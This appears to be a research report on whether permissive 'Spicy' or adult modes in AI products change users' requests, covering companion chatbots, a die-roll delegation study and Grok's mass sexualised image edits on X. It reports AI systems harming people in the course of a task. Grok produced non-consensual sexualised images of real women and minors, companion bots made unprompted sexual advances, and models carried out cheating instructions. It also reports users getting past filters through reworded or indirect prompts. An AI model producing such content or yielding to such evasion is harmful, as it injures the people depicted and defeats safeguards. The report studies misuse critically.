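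Enforcement could reduce the movement to sites without checks. In September 2026, Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and £30,000 for failing to answer a request for information, and the site introduced checks. Later that month, Ofcom (2026) announced that it was investigating whether Pornhub's checks meet British law. Stopping people from getting around checks without affecting others is harder. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) warns that governments may be tempted to ban VPNs, which many employees need for work, or to restrict which operating systems people can install.

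The American laws would probably not cover most general-purpose chatbots. They apply to sites where more than about a third of the content is sexual material harmful to minors, which excludes mainstream platforms such as Reddit (*The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, 2026). A chatbot with an adult mode may also fall below that threshold.

A VPN can get around an AI product's block if the block depends on location, but it would not help a user whose account has to pass the same age check everywhere. Switching to another product would remain easy wherever a competitor offers similar content without a check. People who want fake nudes could also use image models that run on their own computers, where no company controls entry.

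## Whether permissive modes change what people ask for

If users in a permissive mode send five times as many misuse requests as other users, the mode may have attracted people who already sent such requests (selection), prompted new ones (a behavioural effect) or taken in users from a stricter product (displacement). A count of outputs, such as the number of sexualised images on X, which rose and then fell, cannot distinguish between these explanations.

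### What data would reveal each effect

To test for selection, a company could check its logs for what people requested before they turned the mode on. If future users of the mode were already sending more misuse requests than others, and the system was refusing those requests, the mode probably attracted these people without changing what they asked for. The logs would have to include refused requests, because counting only fulfilled ones would make it look as if the misuse began when people turned the mode on.

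If permissive modes change what people ask for, a person's requests should change more after they turn one on than those of similar people who do not. This comparison can overstate the effect, because people may turn on a mode when they have just thought of a use for it, and some of the change might have happened anyway.

Past refusals can also distort what usage logs show about people's interests. Someone who expects an ordinary chatbot to refuse may never ask, so the log has no record of their interest. If they then make the request in a permissive mode, the mode has not changed what they want. This still counts as a behavioural effect, because they would not have made the request otherwise.

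Researchers cannot detect displacement from one company's logs, because a user who leaves for an unfiltered competitor looks the same as one who has lost interest. They would need to follow people across products, as Brown, Davis and Pope did with browsing histories to study age-check laws. Even browsing histories would miss the use of image models that run on a person's own computer.

### A worked example

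An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on which effect is at work. A product has 1,000,000 users, and 5% of them have opted in to its permissive mode. Those users send an average of 0.10 misuse requests each, and the mode fulfils 60% of them. Everyone else sends an average of 0.02, and the ordinary mode fulfils 5%. Under the formula from the first section, the permissive mode produces 50,000 × 0.10 × 0.60 = 3,000 harmful outputs, and the ordinary mode produces 950,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 950.

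The company then makes the mode the default, and 90% of users end up in it.

| Situation | Misuse requests | Harmful outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 5% in the mode | 24,000 | 3,950 |
| 90% in the mode, newcomers keep their old habits | 24,000 | 13,300 |
| 90% in the mode, newcomers behave like those who opted in | 92,000 | 54,100 |

If newcomers keep their old habits, harmful outputs more than triple because the system fulfils more of the same requests. The other 40,800 harmful outputs appear only if the mode changes people's behaviour. A company that assumed all users would act like the early ones could therefore overestimate the harm by a factor of four.

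The company could soon tell which case it was in from the average number of misuse requests per user in the mode. If the mode changes behaviour, the average will stay at 0.10. If the early users were unusual, it will fall to about 0.024 as ordinary users join. The company could mistake that fall for an improvement, although harmful outputs would have more than tripled.

Stricter refusals reduce harmful outputs in both cases, but they do not cancel the effect of a mode that leads people to make more misuse requests. If the permissive mode also fulfilled only 5% of misuse requests, the product would generate 1,200 harmful outputs if users' habits stayed the same and 4,600 if newcomers behaved like the early users.

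### Cheating through vague instructions

The closest experiment on AI interfaces is about lying for money. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, showed Americans ten die rolls and paid them according to the numbers they reported, from one cent for a 1 to six cents for a 6. The researchers randomly assigned each person either to report the rolls themselves or to use one of three methods to instruct a simple computer program that reported for them.

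| Method | What participants did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| Own report | Entered each result | About 95% |
| Rules | Stated which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Training data | Chose one of three sets of example reports | About 50% |
| Goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to the moral discomfort of cheating, which includes having to see oneself as dishonest. A person who writes rules has to spell out the lie, for example by telling the program to report a 6 whenever the die shows a 1, whereas someone who turns the dial towards profit leaves the method to the program and can tell themselves that they never asked it to lie.

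The scoring probably exaggerates the effect of the dial. The dial had seven settings, and the researchers counted only "maximize accuracy" as honest, so someone who picked a setting at random would have counted as honest about 14% of the time. The direction of the result is more certain than its size. The main findings held when the researchers compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into categories, and when they reworded the labels at the ends of the dial.

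The 597 participants could not choose their method, so selection cannot explain the differences between groups. In a second experiment, 801 people were offered a program but could decline it and report the rolls themselves. About half of them delegated, regardless of which method they were offered, although the researchers had expected the vaguer methods to attract more users. Honesty among those who delegated was almost the same as in the first experiment, so the vague interfaces still changed what people requested.

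Typed instructions had a much weaker effect than the dial. When 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, close to the result for rules. They asked for no more cheating from a machine than from a human assistant. But GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98% of requests for full cheating and Llama 3.3 carried out 79%, while about half of the human assistants refused, even though they were paid to comply.

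This suggests that presets are more concerning than permission alone. A user who types a request to undress a colleague has to put the act into words, as the participants who wrote rules did. Uploading the colleague's photograph and tapping "Spicy" is closer to turning the dial, because the preset supplies the instruction.

The experiment is only an analogy for a permissive mode. Köbis and colleagues varied how explicitly people had to ask, but every method allowed them to cheat. A permissive mode changes what the system allows, and users may still have to ask explicitly. The die-roll task also had no identifiable victim, and participants cheated for a few cents. People who would misreport a die roll for money might refuse to make a fake nude, and those who want one might not need deniability to ask for it.

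Selection and behavioural effects can also occur together. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* cites work by Cohn and colleagues, who found that people cheated about three times as much when dealing with a machine as with a person. Dishonest people also preferred the machine. If a company offered such a choice and compared the two groups, the difference between them would combine both effects.

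### Who starts harmful exchanges with companion chatbots

Real conversations with companion chatbots, which play a friend, partner or fictional character, provide evidence on this question. Users would usually start the harmful exchanges if they already intended to make harmful requests, but the chatbot would often start them if the product led people into them.

For *Illusions of Intimacy*, Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025) collected more than 30,000 conversations from screenshots that users had posted on Reddit in 2022 and 2023. They scored every message with OpenAI's moderation classifier and found extremely harmful content in 26.78% of the conversations. They also recorded the message at which each side first crossed the threshold. The table totals their counts for the first four messages in a screenshot.

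| Type of content | Message 1: user | Message 1: chatbot | Messages 2–4: user | Messages 2–4: chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 674 | 383 | 594 | 879 |
| Violence | 662 | 623 | 814 | 1,286 |
| Harassment | 827 | 679 | 1,120 | 1,660 |
| Self-harm | 48 | 14 | 116 | 56 |

Chu and colleagues conclude that users overwhelmingly start the harmful exchanges. Their counts support this for self-harm. In the other categories, users introduce the harmful content more often than chatbots only in the opening message, and chatbots do so more often after that. Over all four messages, sexual content came first from users in 1,268 instances and from chatbots in 1,262.

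Chatbots also encouraged sexual and violent content that users introduced, playing along with roughly 60–70% of those messages and rarely refusing. These shares are approximate because the AI model used to sort the replies gave the same labels as human judges only 61.3% of the time.

The larger problem is that the screenshots rarely show the start of a conversation, and half of them show five messages or fewer. A user who seems to have started an exchange may have been answering an earlier message that isn't shown. People also tend to post what is shocking or funny, as Chu and colleagues acknowledge, so the sample overstates how often extreme exchanges happen.

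Other collections show that either the user or the chatbot can start a harmful exchange. In *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) examined 35,390 excerpts from Replika's Reddit forum and identified harmful behaviour by the chatbot in 10,371 of them. In some, Replika made sexual advances and the user told it to stop. In another, a user wanted to drink heavily and Replika offered to help. The share of harmful excerpts is weak evidence of how often users make harmful requests, because the researchers were looking for harmful behaviour by the chatbot. The app store reviews that Namvarpour and colleagues collected are similarly skewed towards the chatbot's behaviour. One reviewer had been using Replika to talk through problems when it suddenly suggested sending "sexy pictures".

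Interviews give some idea of how a product that rarely refuses might affect its users. Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Her*, spoke to 16 people who used role-play companions. One man who repeatedly started sexual conversations said he had to be "very careful" not to go further, because "the system can give you anything". Another participant complained that characters became too sexual against their wishes. The first account fits the idea that people test limits when they expect the system to comply. In the second, the chatbot produced sexual content without being asked.

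Deng and colleagues then logged 17,305 exchanges between 102 people and characters modelled on those of Character.AI, a service where users create and share chatbots. After automatic screening and a manual check, they flagged only 23 as sexual. By contrast, *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) reports romantic or intimate role-play in 68.0% of the chat sessions that users donated to researchers, and "risky and dark" role-play in 30.7%.

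Romance is a much broader category than flagged sexual content, so these figures do not directly contradict each other. Deng and colleagues' participants were also being paid to use an unfamiliar research platform and knew that researchers would see their conversations, whereas people who donate old chats wrote them with no researcher present. A study of permissive modes could easily find a low or a high rate of misuse depending on how it recruited people.

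None of these studies compared a permissive mode with an ordinary one. Much of what they flagged involved invented characters, so it was probably not misuse.

### When Replika removed erotic role-play

Removing a permissive mode can test whether it led people to make some requests they would not otherwise have made. If it did, those requests should fade once the mode is gone. If people wanted the content all along, they should keep trying, complain or look elsewhere.

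On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italian users' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika's owner, Luka, strengthened its age checks and removed erotic role-play, a paid feature, for users worldwide. Chatbots that had previously taken part in it began replying "let's change the subject". On 24 March, Luka let people who had signed up before 1 February go back to the old version.

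*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before Replika removed erotic roleplay to about 141 a day afterwards. Positive posts also rose, from 24 to 60 a day, because people were posting much more overall. The removal probably caused the increase in the share of negative posts, since that share did not rise in the same way during the same weeks of 2022 or after a different Replika update in June 2023.

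The complaints lasted for most of the month, which suggests that users still wanted erotic role-play after it was removed. But many had also lost the companion they knew. In *Me and My Bot*, Fabes (2026) quotes Luka's chief executive as saying that after the update the companions' "personality was gone". *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a comparison between the reaction to this update and the reaction to OpenAI replacing GPT-4 with GPT-5. Posts about Replika expressed more sadness and more often described the companion as completely lost. Users who thought of their chatbot as a partner were also more likely to long for its old self.

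De Freitas and colleagues measured the mood of posts, not what people typed to Replika or whether they cancelled. Users may have stopped asking for sex scenes the next day or gone on asking for weeks, whether or not they posted angrily. Erotic role-play with an invented companion is also legal adult content, so even complete records of requests and cancellations would be only indirect evidence of how a permissive mode affects misuse.

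The partial return made a better test possible, which Luka could run on its own records. A person who joined on 31 January could get erotic role-play back and a person who joined on 2 February could not, although the two probably wanted similar things. Comparing people who signed up just before and just after the cut-off could show whether renewed access changed what they asked for. Luka would have to include everyone who had joined, even those who left before March, because people who stayed despite losing the feature were unlikely to be typical.

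### Whether stricter products send users elsewhere

A common argument for permissive modes is that if a mainstream product refuses people, they will go to one with no safeguards. Complaints about companion apps show that many users resent stricter filters. Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, read 2,078 Reddit posts by users of Character.AI, which has restricted sexual replies over the past few years. In these posts, users complained far more often about too little sexual content than about too much.

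Some users stayed and exchanged advice on how to phrase messages so that the filter would miss them. Another user, who found a favourite character "passive" and forgetful, got bored after a few messages and drifted between social media apps, but apparently did not move to an unfiltered chatbot.

Interest in intimate role-play also persisted on Character.AI despite the filters. Of the 1,468 most popular characters in English, 63% had descriptions that set up an intimate relationship, as did 51% of a random sample of 1,000. Some of that popularity may date from before the stricter rules, since popularity builds up over years. Users' messages were also private, so the evidence comes from descriptions, which show what the characters' creators wanted.

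Complaints about rules have taken up more of the public discussion over time. Chang, Huh–Yoo and Razi (2026), in *Technically Love*, analysed 3,383 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2025 by people who described romantic relationships with AI. The topics shifted from positive accounts of intimacy towards platform rules, technical problems and effects on people's lives. Post counts do not measure how many people left a service. Fabes found that about 21% of posts about users' own companions concerned continuity, but this category combines moves to other services with memory problems and changes of personality.

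A more recent case is China, where rules for companion services, issued in April 2026 and in force since 15 July, prohibit providers from inducing emotional dependence and from offering virtual partners to minors. Several large providers restricted or withdrew companions that users had created, while others adjusted their services and kept operating. In *When AI Companions Disappear*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 89 posts and 3,430 comments and replies on the social network RedNote. Some users kept their original companions, some moved them to other services or rebuilt them, and others stopped putting effort into the relationship.

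Moving was often unsatisfactory. Users who had saved their conversations did not always recover the shared memories or familiar manner, and running a companion on their own computer took equipment and skills that many lacked. Yuan and colleagues did not estimate how many people chose each course. People who post about losing a companion are probably more attached than most, so they may be more determined to find a replacement or less willing to accept one.

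Some users also describe going further after they found a more permissive service. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) quotes a user who began using a service named Spicy Chat and said "it spiraled into degeneracy pretty quickly". This would fit displacement followed by a behavioural effect, but it is one person's account, and filters on other services may have played no part.

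The best figures on how much use moves between sites still come from Brown, Davis and Pope's study of pornography sites. In that study, about as much viewing stopped as moved to sites without age checks.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a product receives 1,000 misuse requests and fulfils 60% of them, then becomes stricter and fulfils only 5%. Requests that move elsewhere go to an unfiltered service that fulfils 95%. About 61% of the requests would have to move before the change increased harm, measured by the total number fulfilled.

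- If nobody moves, harmful outputs fall from 600 to 50.
- If a fifth of the requests move, the total across both services is 230.
- The total returns to 600 only if about 61% of the requests move.

If people also ask for twice as much on the unfiltered service, the break-even point falls to about 30%. The argument that strictness backfires therefore depends partly on whether the unfiltered product changes what people ask for. If it does not, most misuse would have to move to the unfiltered service before strictness did more harm than good.

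People who misuse generative AI may well switch products more readily than other users. Someone who wants a fake nude has no attachment to a particular image generator, whereas a Replika user who leaves loses a familiar partner. The evidence shows that some people go elsewhere for permissive content and many do not, but it comes almost entirely from people who wanted legal material. It does not justify the claim that refusing misuse only moves it elsewhere.

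### The missing experiment

A randomised trial in a real product could separate these effects. The company would randomly divide adult users into four groups and give them all the same two modes, with identical models, system prompts and filters. The permissive mode would be on by default for two groups and off for the other two. Within each pair, the permissive mode would be called "Spicy" for one group and a plainer name, such as "adult content", for the other. All users could change the setting.

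The trial should record each request before a filter or the model can refuse it, and should separately store any text that a preset adds. The first request after a user sees the mode is the most informative, because people learn from each refusal what not to ask. Experiments on chatbot labels have mostly measured people's opinions rather than their requests.

The researchers would have to compare everyone assigned to one default with everyone assigned to the other, regardless of which mode they used. Comparing only those who used the permissive mode would bring back the selection effect. Misuse requests per user will be higher in the group with the permissive mode on by default if that mode changes behaviour, and the same in both groups if the default only sorts people between modes. Comparing the two names would show whether the label also matters.

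Misuse is rare, so the trial would need many people. The table gives the approximate number of users needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

| Users who send a misuse request, ordinary default | Users who send one, permissive default | Users needed per side |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 1,100 |
| 2% | 2.4% | 21,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 |
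| 0.1% | 0.12% | 431,000 |

The trial can use the same participants to test both the name and the default setting, since half of each default group sees each name. It would need about four times as many people to detect an effect of the same size when testing whether the name matters more with the mode on by default.

Classifier errors also make misuse hard to count. If 0.1% of users make a misuse request and a classifier wrongly flags 1% of the others, it will produce about ten false alarms for every real case. People would have to check a sample of the flagged requests without knowing which group each request came from.

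The main ethical objection to the trial is that it might encourage some users to harm people who never agreed to take part. The company could reduce this risk by blocking misuse equally strictly in both modes and having the permissive mode unlock only legal adult content. The researchers would still learn what people asked for, and nobody would receive a fake nude unless a filter failed. An independent committee could set a level of misuse requests at which the trial must stop. Outside researchers could receive counts instead of the requests, which might contain victims' names and photographs.

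A trial with this safeguard, which blocks all misuse, can measure whether a default or a name prompts people to ask, but not whether getting what they asked for leads them to ask for more. The man who told Deng and colleagues that the system could give him anything was describing the second possibility.

Researchers do run large experiments on risky AI behaviour. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. A review board at Google DeepMind, chaired by independent academics, supervised the studies. A trial of that size could detect a rise from 2% to about 2.9% in the share of participants who misuse a product, but a share of 0.1% would have to more than triple before the trial could detect the change. The participants also came from crowd-working platforms, and paid participants who know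 that researchers are watching are unlikely to request fake nudes of their colleagues.

Only companies with large products have both enough users and records of what those users normally type. Deng and colleagues built an imitation of Character.AI because they could not get suitable access to the real service. Kieserman and colleagues gathered descriptions of more than 5.7 million of its characters, but no private conversations. Companies have reasons to withhold such logs, including their users' privacy, and little to gain from publishing evidence that a profitable mode increases misuse. Researchers can ask users to donate their chats, but someone who has used a chatbot to harm another person is unlikely to volunteer the evidence.

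## The Grok case: the "Spicy" preset and image editing on X

Grok's sexualised images came from two products that worked differently, though news reports often describe them as a single scandal about a "spicy" mode. Grok Imagine, launched in August 2025, had a "Spicy" preset that users picked from a menu. From late December 2025, people on X, Musk's social network, could also reply to a photograph and have Grok's public account alter it. They did not have to turn on a permissive mode to do this, so the preset was not directly involved.

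### The Verge's test of the "Spicy" preset

The Verge's *Grok's 'spicy' video setting instantly made me Taylor Swift nude deepfakes* (2025) describes a reporter's test of Grok Imagine within days of its launch. The reporter typed a harmless prompt about Taylor Swift at a music festival and got more than 30 pictures, several of which already showed her in revealing clothes. The reporter then chose to turn one into a video, selected "Spicy" and confirmed a birth year. The resulting video, the reporter's first attempt, showed Swift tearing off her clothes and dancing topless, although the prompt had not mentioned nudity.

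When the reporter directly asked for nude pictures of Swift, or of people in general, the image generator returned blank squares.

A log of what the reporter typed before making the video would contain only one harmless request, because the instruction that led to the nudity came from the preset. This kind of misuse can therefore increase without any change in what people type.

The comparison between typed requests and the "Spicy" preset is imperfect because the blank squares came from the still-image generator and the nudity came from the video generator. A fairer test would have been to type a request for nudity under the video menu's "Custom" option. If "Custom" had blocked the request while "Spicy" produced nudity, the preset would have been the likely cause. The Verge describes no such attempt, so weaker filters in the video generator could also explain the difference.

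The preset's results also varied. Some of the other videos showed Swift swaying or gesturing at her clothes, while several showed her ripping most of them off. A user who picks "Spicy" presumably expects something suggestive, but could not tell from the name how explicit a particular video would be. One reporter's attempts are not enough to estimate how often the preset produced nudity. Musk said users had generated more than 34 million images in the first few days, but that figure covers the whole product.

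The menu still offered "Spicy" for pictures of children, but in all of the reporter's tests the preset added only generic movement. The system could evidently withhold the preset's usual effect depending on who was in the picture. xAI's rules also banned pornographic likenesses of real people, but the system did not block the video of Swift.

Lawsuits by Virginia and Oregon allege that xAI built the "Spicy" mode to produce nudity, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026). If the states prove this, the main fault would be the preset's purpose, and a better filter would have been only a partial remedy.

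Grok's chatbot had named modes before Grok Imagine existed. Its early "fun" mode and later "unhinged" mode mainly changed the style of its replies, whereas "Fun" in Grok Imagine is a video preset. No published study appears to have measured whether the chatbot modes changed what people asked for.

### Public image editing on X

X launched the editing feature on 29 December 2025, according to *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*, an Independent article reposted by Newswav. On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on top. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), reports that interest in the feature "exploded" that day. Users asked Grok to undress women and children in real photographs, put them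 in bikinis or place them in sexual positions, and Grok's account posted the results publicly.

*Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that by 3 January, Grok's account had posted that "we've identified lapses in safeguards". The account belongs to a chatbot, so the post is weak evidence of what xAI's staff knew or were doing.

On 8 January, X limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users, according to Conger and colleagues, though other outlets say 9 January. The limit significantly reduced the number of images. But paying users could still have Grok undress people, and the web version remained free, according to a timeline by Futurism (2026).

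On 14 January, X began blocking edits that put real people in revealing clothes. The block also applied to paying users, according to Politis' *'X' Rated*. Grok's account then ignored most requests for bikinis but still produced pictures of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions did not cover Grok's own app or website, where users could still make sexual images in private.

### How many of the images were sexual

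Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January. Conger and colleagues took these totals from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X.

To estimate how many of the images were sexual, the journalists ran two AI models on 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January. One model found the images that contained women, and the other judged whether those images were sexual. They also checked a selection by hand. The journalists concluded that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, most likely contained sexualised images of women.

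The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that studies online abuse, used a broader definition, counting images of men, women or children in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. In a random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January, 12,995 (65%) met this definition, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. From this share, the group estimated a total of about three million sexualised images. The sample also included 101 sexualised images of children, from which the group estimated a total of more than 23,000.

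The group did not examine the prompts behind the images. Its report therefore did not establish how many were made without the consent of the people shown, as an AFP story on SpaceDaily points out. The group's count would include an image of a woman who asked Grok to edit her own photograph to show her in a swimsuit, as well as an image of an invented person in underwear.

AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates algorithms, found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of about 20,000 images, and 81% of those people presented as women (*Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors*, 2026). Women in minimal attire therefore made up roughly 43% of all the images, close to the 41% in The New York Times. The three estimates differ partly because the Center for Countering Digital Hate and AI Forensics also counted men.

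Figures for shorter periods are harder to compare. On 31 December, the detection company Copyleaks found about one non-consensual sexualised image a minute in the stream it observed, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*. Copyleaks called this estimate conservative and tried to count only images made without consent. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* cites another analysis, covering 24 hours, that found up to 6,700 sexualised images an hour, or more than 110 a minute. TechSpot reports that the researcher Genevieve Oh put the sexualised share of Grok's images at 85%.

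### The Delft study of later conversations

The most careful measurement of non-consensual images was made after the restrictions. In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) of Delft University of Technology used ten accounts to visit Grok's public replies page at random times between 19 February and 27 March 2026. They collected about two million conversations. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of them, and the images were still available in 50,041.

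The researchers used an AI model to search these conversations for cases in which a user explicitly asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and Grok complied. The model flagged 2,643 cases, and a human annotator confirmed 1,526 of them, or 3.05% of all the conversations. In 57 of the confirmed cases, the user claimed to be the person in the picture. Without those, there were 1,469 cases, or 2.94%. The researchers could not verify consent in either group, since a user may have falsely claimed to be the person in a stranger's photograph, and some of the other people pictured may have agreed to a friend's request.

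Several sources of error could change the rate somewhat. The researchers checked the model against human judgements on 200 conversations, half of them flagged. The model found 98.5% of the true requests, which is consistent with one missed request among the 100 unflagged conversations. If it missed a request in one of every hundred unflagged conversations overall, and Grok complied each time, the true rate would be about 4%. X or the users may have removed some of the worst images before the researchers could view them. But even if all 1,436 conversations with missing images were additional cases, the rate would be below 6%.

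A small group of users made many of the images. The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, about 4.2% of those who had asked for a picture. Of these, 170 had more than one case and accounted for 56.2% of the total. The nine most active users accounted for 20.3%, roughly 34 cases each. Suspending a few persistent users might therefore have prevented a substantial share of the abuse, unless they had opened new accounts.

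Most requests asked Grok to change an existing photograph step by step. About 60% asked for more revealing clothes, 54% for a sexualised outfit, and 42% for Grok to remove clothing or show more of the body. Others asked it to change the person's pose or make fabric transparent. Many of these requests would look innocuous without the photograph, so a filter that reads only the text could miss them. Only 5.2% specifically asked for swimwear. X's ban on bikini edits may have pushed users towards other outfits, but there are no comparable figures from before the ban.

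Four in five of the people depicted presented as women. The AI model classified 22.7% as private individuals, but its labels for people's public roles were right only 52% of the time, so that share is very rough.

### Why the figures can't simply be subtracted

It is tempting to conclude that X's restrictions cut abuse from 65% of images to 3%. But these percentages measure different things.

| Source | Period | What counted | Result |
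|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% of about 20,000 images |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | Sexualised women | At least 41% of images |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised men, women or children | 65% of 20,000 images |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | An explicit request to sexualise a real person, which Grok fulfilled | 2.94–3.05% of 50,041 conversations |

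An image could meet the campaign group's definition but not the Delft one if the person was invented or the user had asked for something innocent. The Delft researchers also counted conversations, which can contain more than one image.

How far the rate fell depends on how many of the earlier sexualised images would have met the stricter definition. That number is unknown, so the table shows results for three possibilities, treating images and conversations as equivalent.

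| Share of the earlier sexualised images that meet the Delft definition | Implied rate around New Year | Fall to 3.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.3% | 6% |
| 25% | 16% | 81% |
| 75% | 49% | 94% |

There is some evidence for a high share. According to The Guardian, a doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin collected about 500 posts, and nearly three quarters were requests to add or remove clothing in non-consensual images of real women or minors. The sample may be too small to represent millions of posts, and Grok may have refused some of the requests. The sample still makes a large fall more likely than almost no fall.

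The people making requests had changed too. By February, only paying subscribers could create images through Grok's account, and they may have been more or less inclined to misuse it than the wider public in early January. A change in the rate could therefore come from the filters, the limit to subscribers or fading interest. Fontana and colleagues conclude that they cannot tell from their data whether such abuse rose, fell or stayed the same.

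If Grok made far fewer pictures in March than in early January, the number of non-consensual images would have fallen even with no change in their share of the total.

### What journalists could still make

Tests with known requests show the compliance rate more clearly, at least for the prompts tested. In January 2026, nine Reuters reporters uploaded fully clothed photographs of themselves and each other to the Grok chatbot and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions. They often told it that the person pictured had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) between 14 and 16 January and 29 of 43 (67%) on 27 and 28 January, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*.

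The difference between the two rounds could be due to chance, and xAI did not say whether it had changed anything in between. In 31 of the 45 successful requests in the first round, the reporters had warned that the person was particularly vulnerable. In 17 of the 45, they had said they would use the picture to degrade the person.

ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama declined every identical or nearly identical request the reporters tried. Grok gave a reason for refusing in only seven cases. At other times it didn't reply, showed a generic error or generated a picture of someone else, and the reporters could not always tell whether it had refused or failed.

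These tests took place in private chats. Reuters found that Grok's public account was no longer producing the same flood of images. The reporters did not ask for full nudity or sex acts, so the rates apply only to milder sexualised images.

A reporter for The Verge later found another gap by uploading photographs of himself. Grok readily undressed him for free in its app, in the chatbot on X and on its website, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*. The website did not require an account.

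In June 2026, WIRED still found sexualised deepfakes of famous women on Grok's website, as the Ukrainian outlet InternetUA reported in *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026). Users got past the restrictions by describing scenes indirectly. Some of the material became unavailable after WIRED contacted the company. The images show that the safeguards sometimes failed, but not how often.

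### What caused the surge

Weak filters help to explain why so many requests produced images, but they can't alone explain why the surge began when it did, unless xAI loosened them at the end of December. If Grok's public account complied with 82% of such requests in early January, as the private chatbot did later that month, cutting the rate to 5% would have prevented about 94% of the resulting images. The other chatbots that Reuters tested refused such requests, although they were also easy to use and well known.

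The default setting made the feature available to everyone without a menu, a label or an age check specific to sexual images. Availability was necessary for the surge, but the timing suggests it was not enough to cause it. The nine days before Musk's posts included the editing feature's first two days. Even if Grok had made all 311,762 images on those two days, the daily average would have been only about a third of the later average. But users often take a few days to discover a new feature, so some growth might have followed without the publicity.

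Musk's posts are the most obvious reason so many people tried the feature at once. In them, he showed his followers what Grok could do and treated it as a joke. The number of sexualised images also clearly rose. Conger and colleagues estimate that there were 1.8 million over the next nine days, almost six times the number of images of all kinds from the previous nine.

It is less clear whether the publicity changed the kinds of pictures people requested. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), the full report on AI Forensics' sample, gives the collection period as 25 December to 1 January inclusive. Most of those dates precede Musk's posts, but Grok made so many more images on the last two days that they may make up most of the sample. The mix of requests before the surge is therefore unknown.

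Seeing each other's requests and results may also have led more users to make these images. According to The Guardian, users coached one another on how to word prompts. This fits the earlier idea that a public feed can change what people consider normal, but the surge would look much the same if many people had independently had the same idea after Musk's posts. To test for imitation, X could compare users who saw altered pictures in their feeds with similar users who did not. The Delft study suggests that imitation was not the whole explanation by February, since repeat users made more than half of the images.

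Grok's ease of use probably increased both the number of requests and the harm from each image. According to Fontana and colleagues, people previously had to take four steps to make and share a sexualised fake of a real person: find a tool, obtain a photograph, generate the picture in private and publish it elsewhere. On X, a user could do all of this with a single reply, often beneath the victim's own post.

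Conger and colleagues compare Grok's output with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes, which had 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Grok posted about 40 times as many sexualised images of women in nine days. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because many of Grok's images only showed people in swimwear and the forum's videos took more work to make.

The limit on 8 January is the best evidence that access mattered, since the number of images dropped once people had to pay. But it's unclear whether people were put off by the price, the effort of paying or the fear of leaving a billing record, and growing criticism of the trend may also have contributed. It's also unclear how many people moved to Grok's free website.

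These causes most likely acted together. Musk's posts and the public feed brought in requests, the simple interface let people make a picture within moments of thinking of it, and weak filters let most requests through. The episode is poor evidence on whether a permissive mode changes what people ask for, because X offered no stricter mode for comparison. It does show that a product can be misused on a very large scale in its ordinary setting.

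### The investigations of X

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January 2026 into whether X had protected people from illegal content and children from pornography. Three days later, it welcomed X's new measures but kept the case open (Ofcom, 2026). In February, it determined that xAI itself fell outside the investigation, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of technology regulation. Ofcom also announced an audit of X and Grok for February and March, in which its staff would use accounts and devices it controlled.

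On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom had found that accounts without a completed age check could sometimes reach age-restricted pornography on X. This fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok, and X fixed it. Ofcom therefore set aside the child-protection part of the case without making findings on it.

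The remaining part covers intimate images shared without consent and child sexual abuse material. Ofcom has reached no conclusion and plans another update before the end of the year. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

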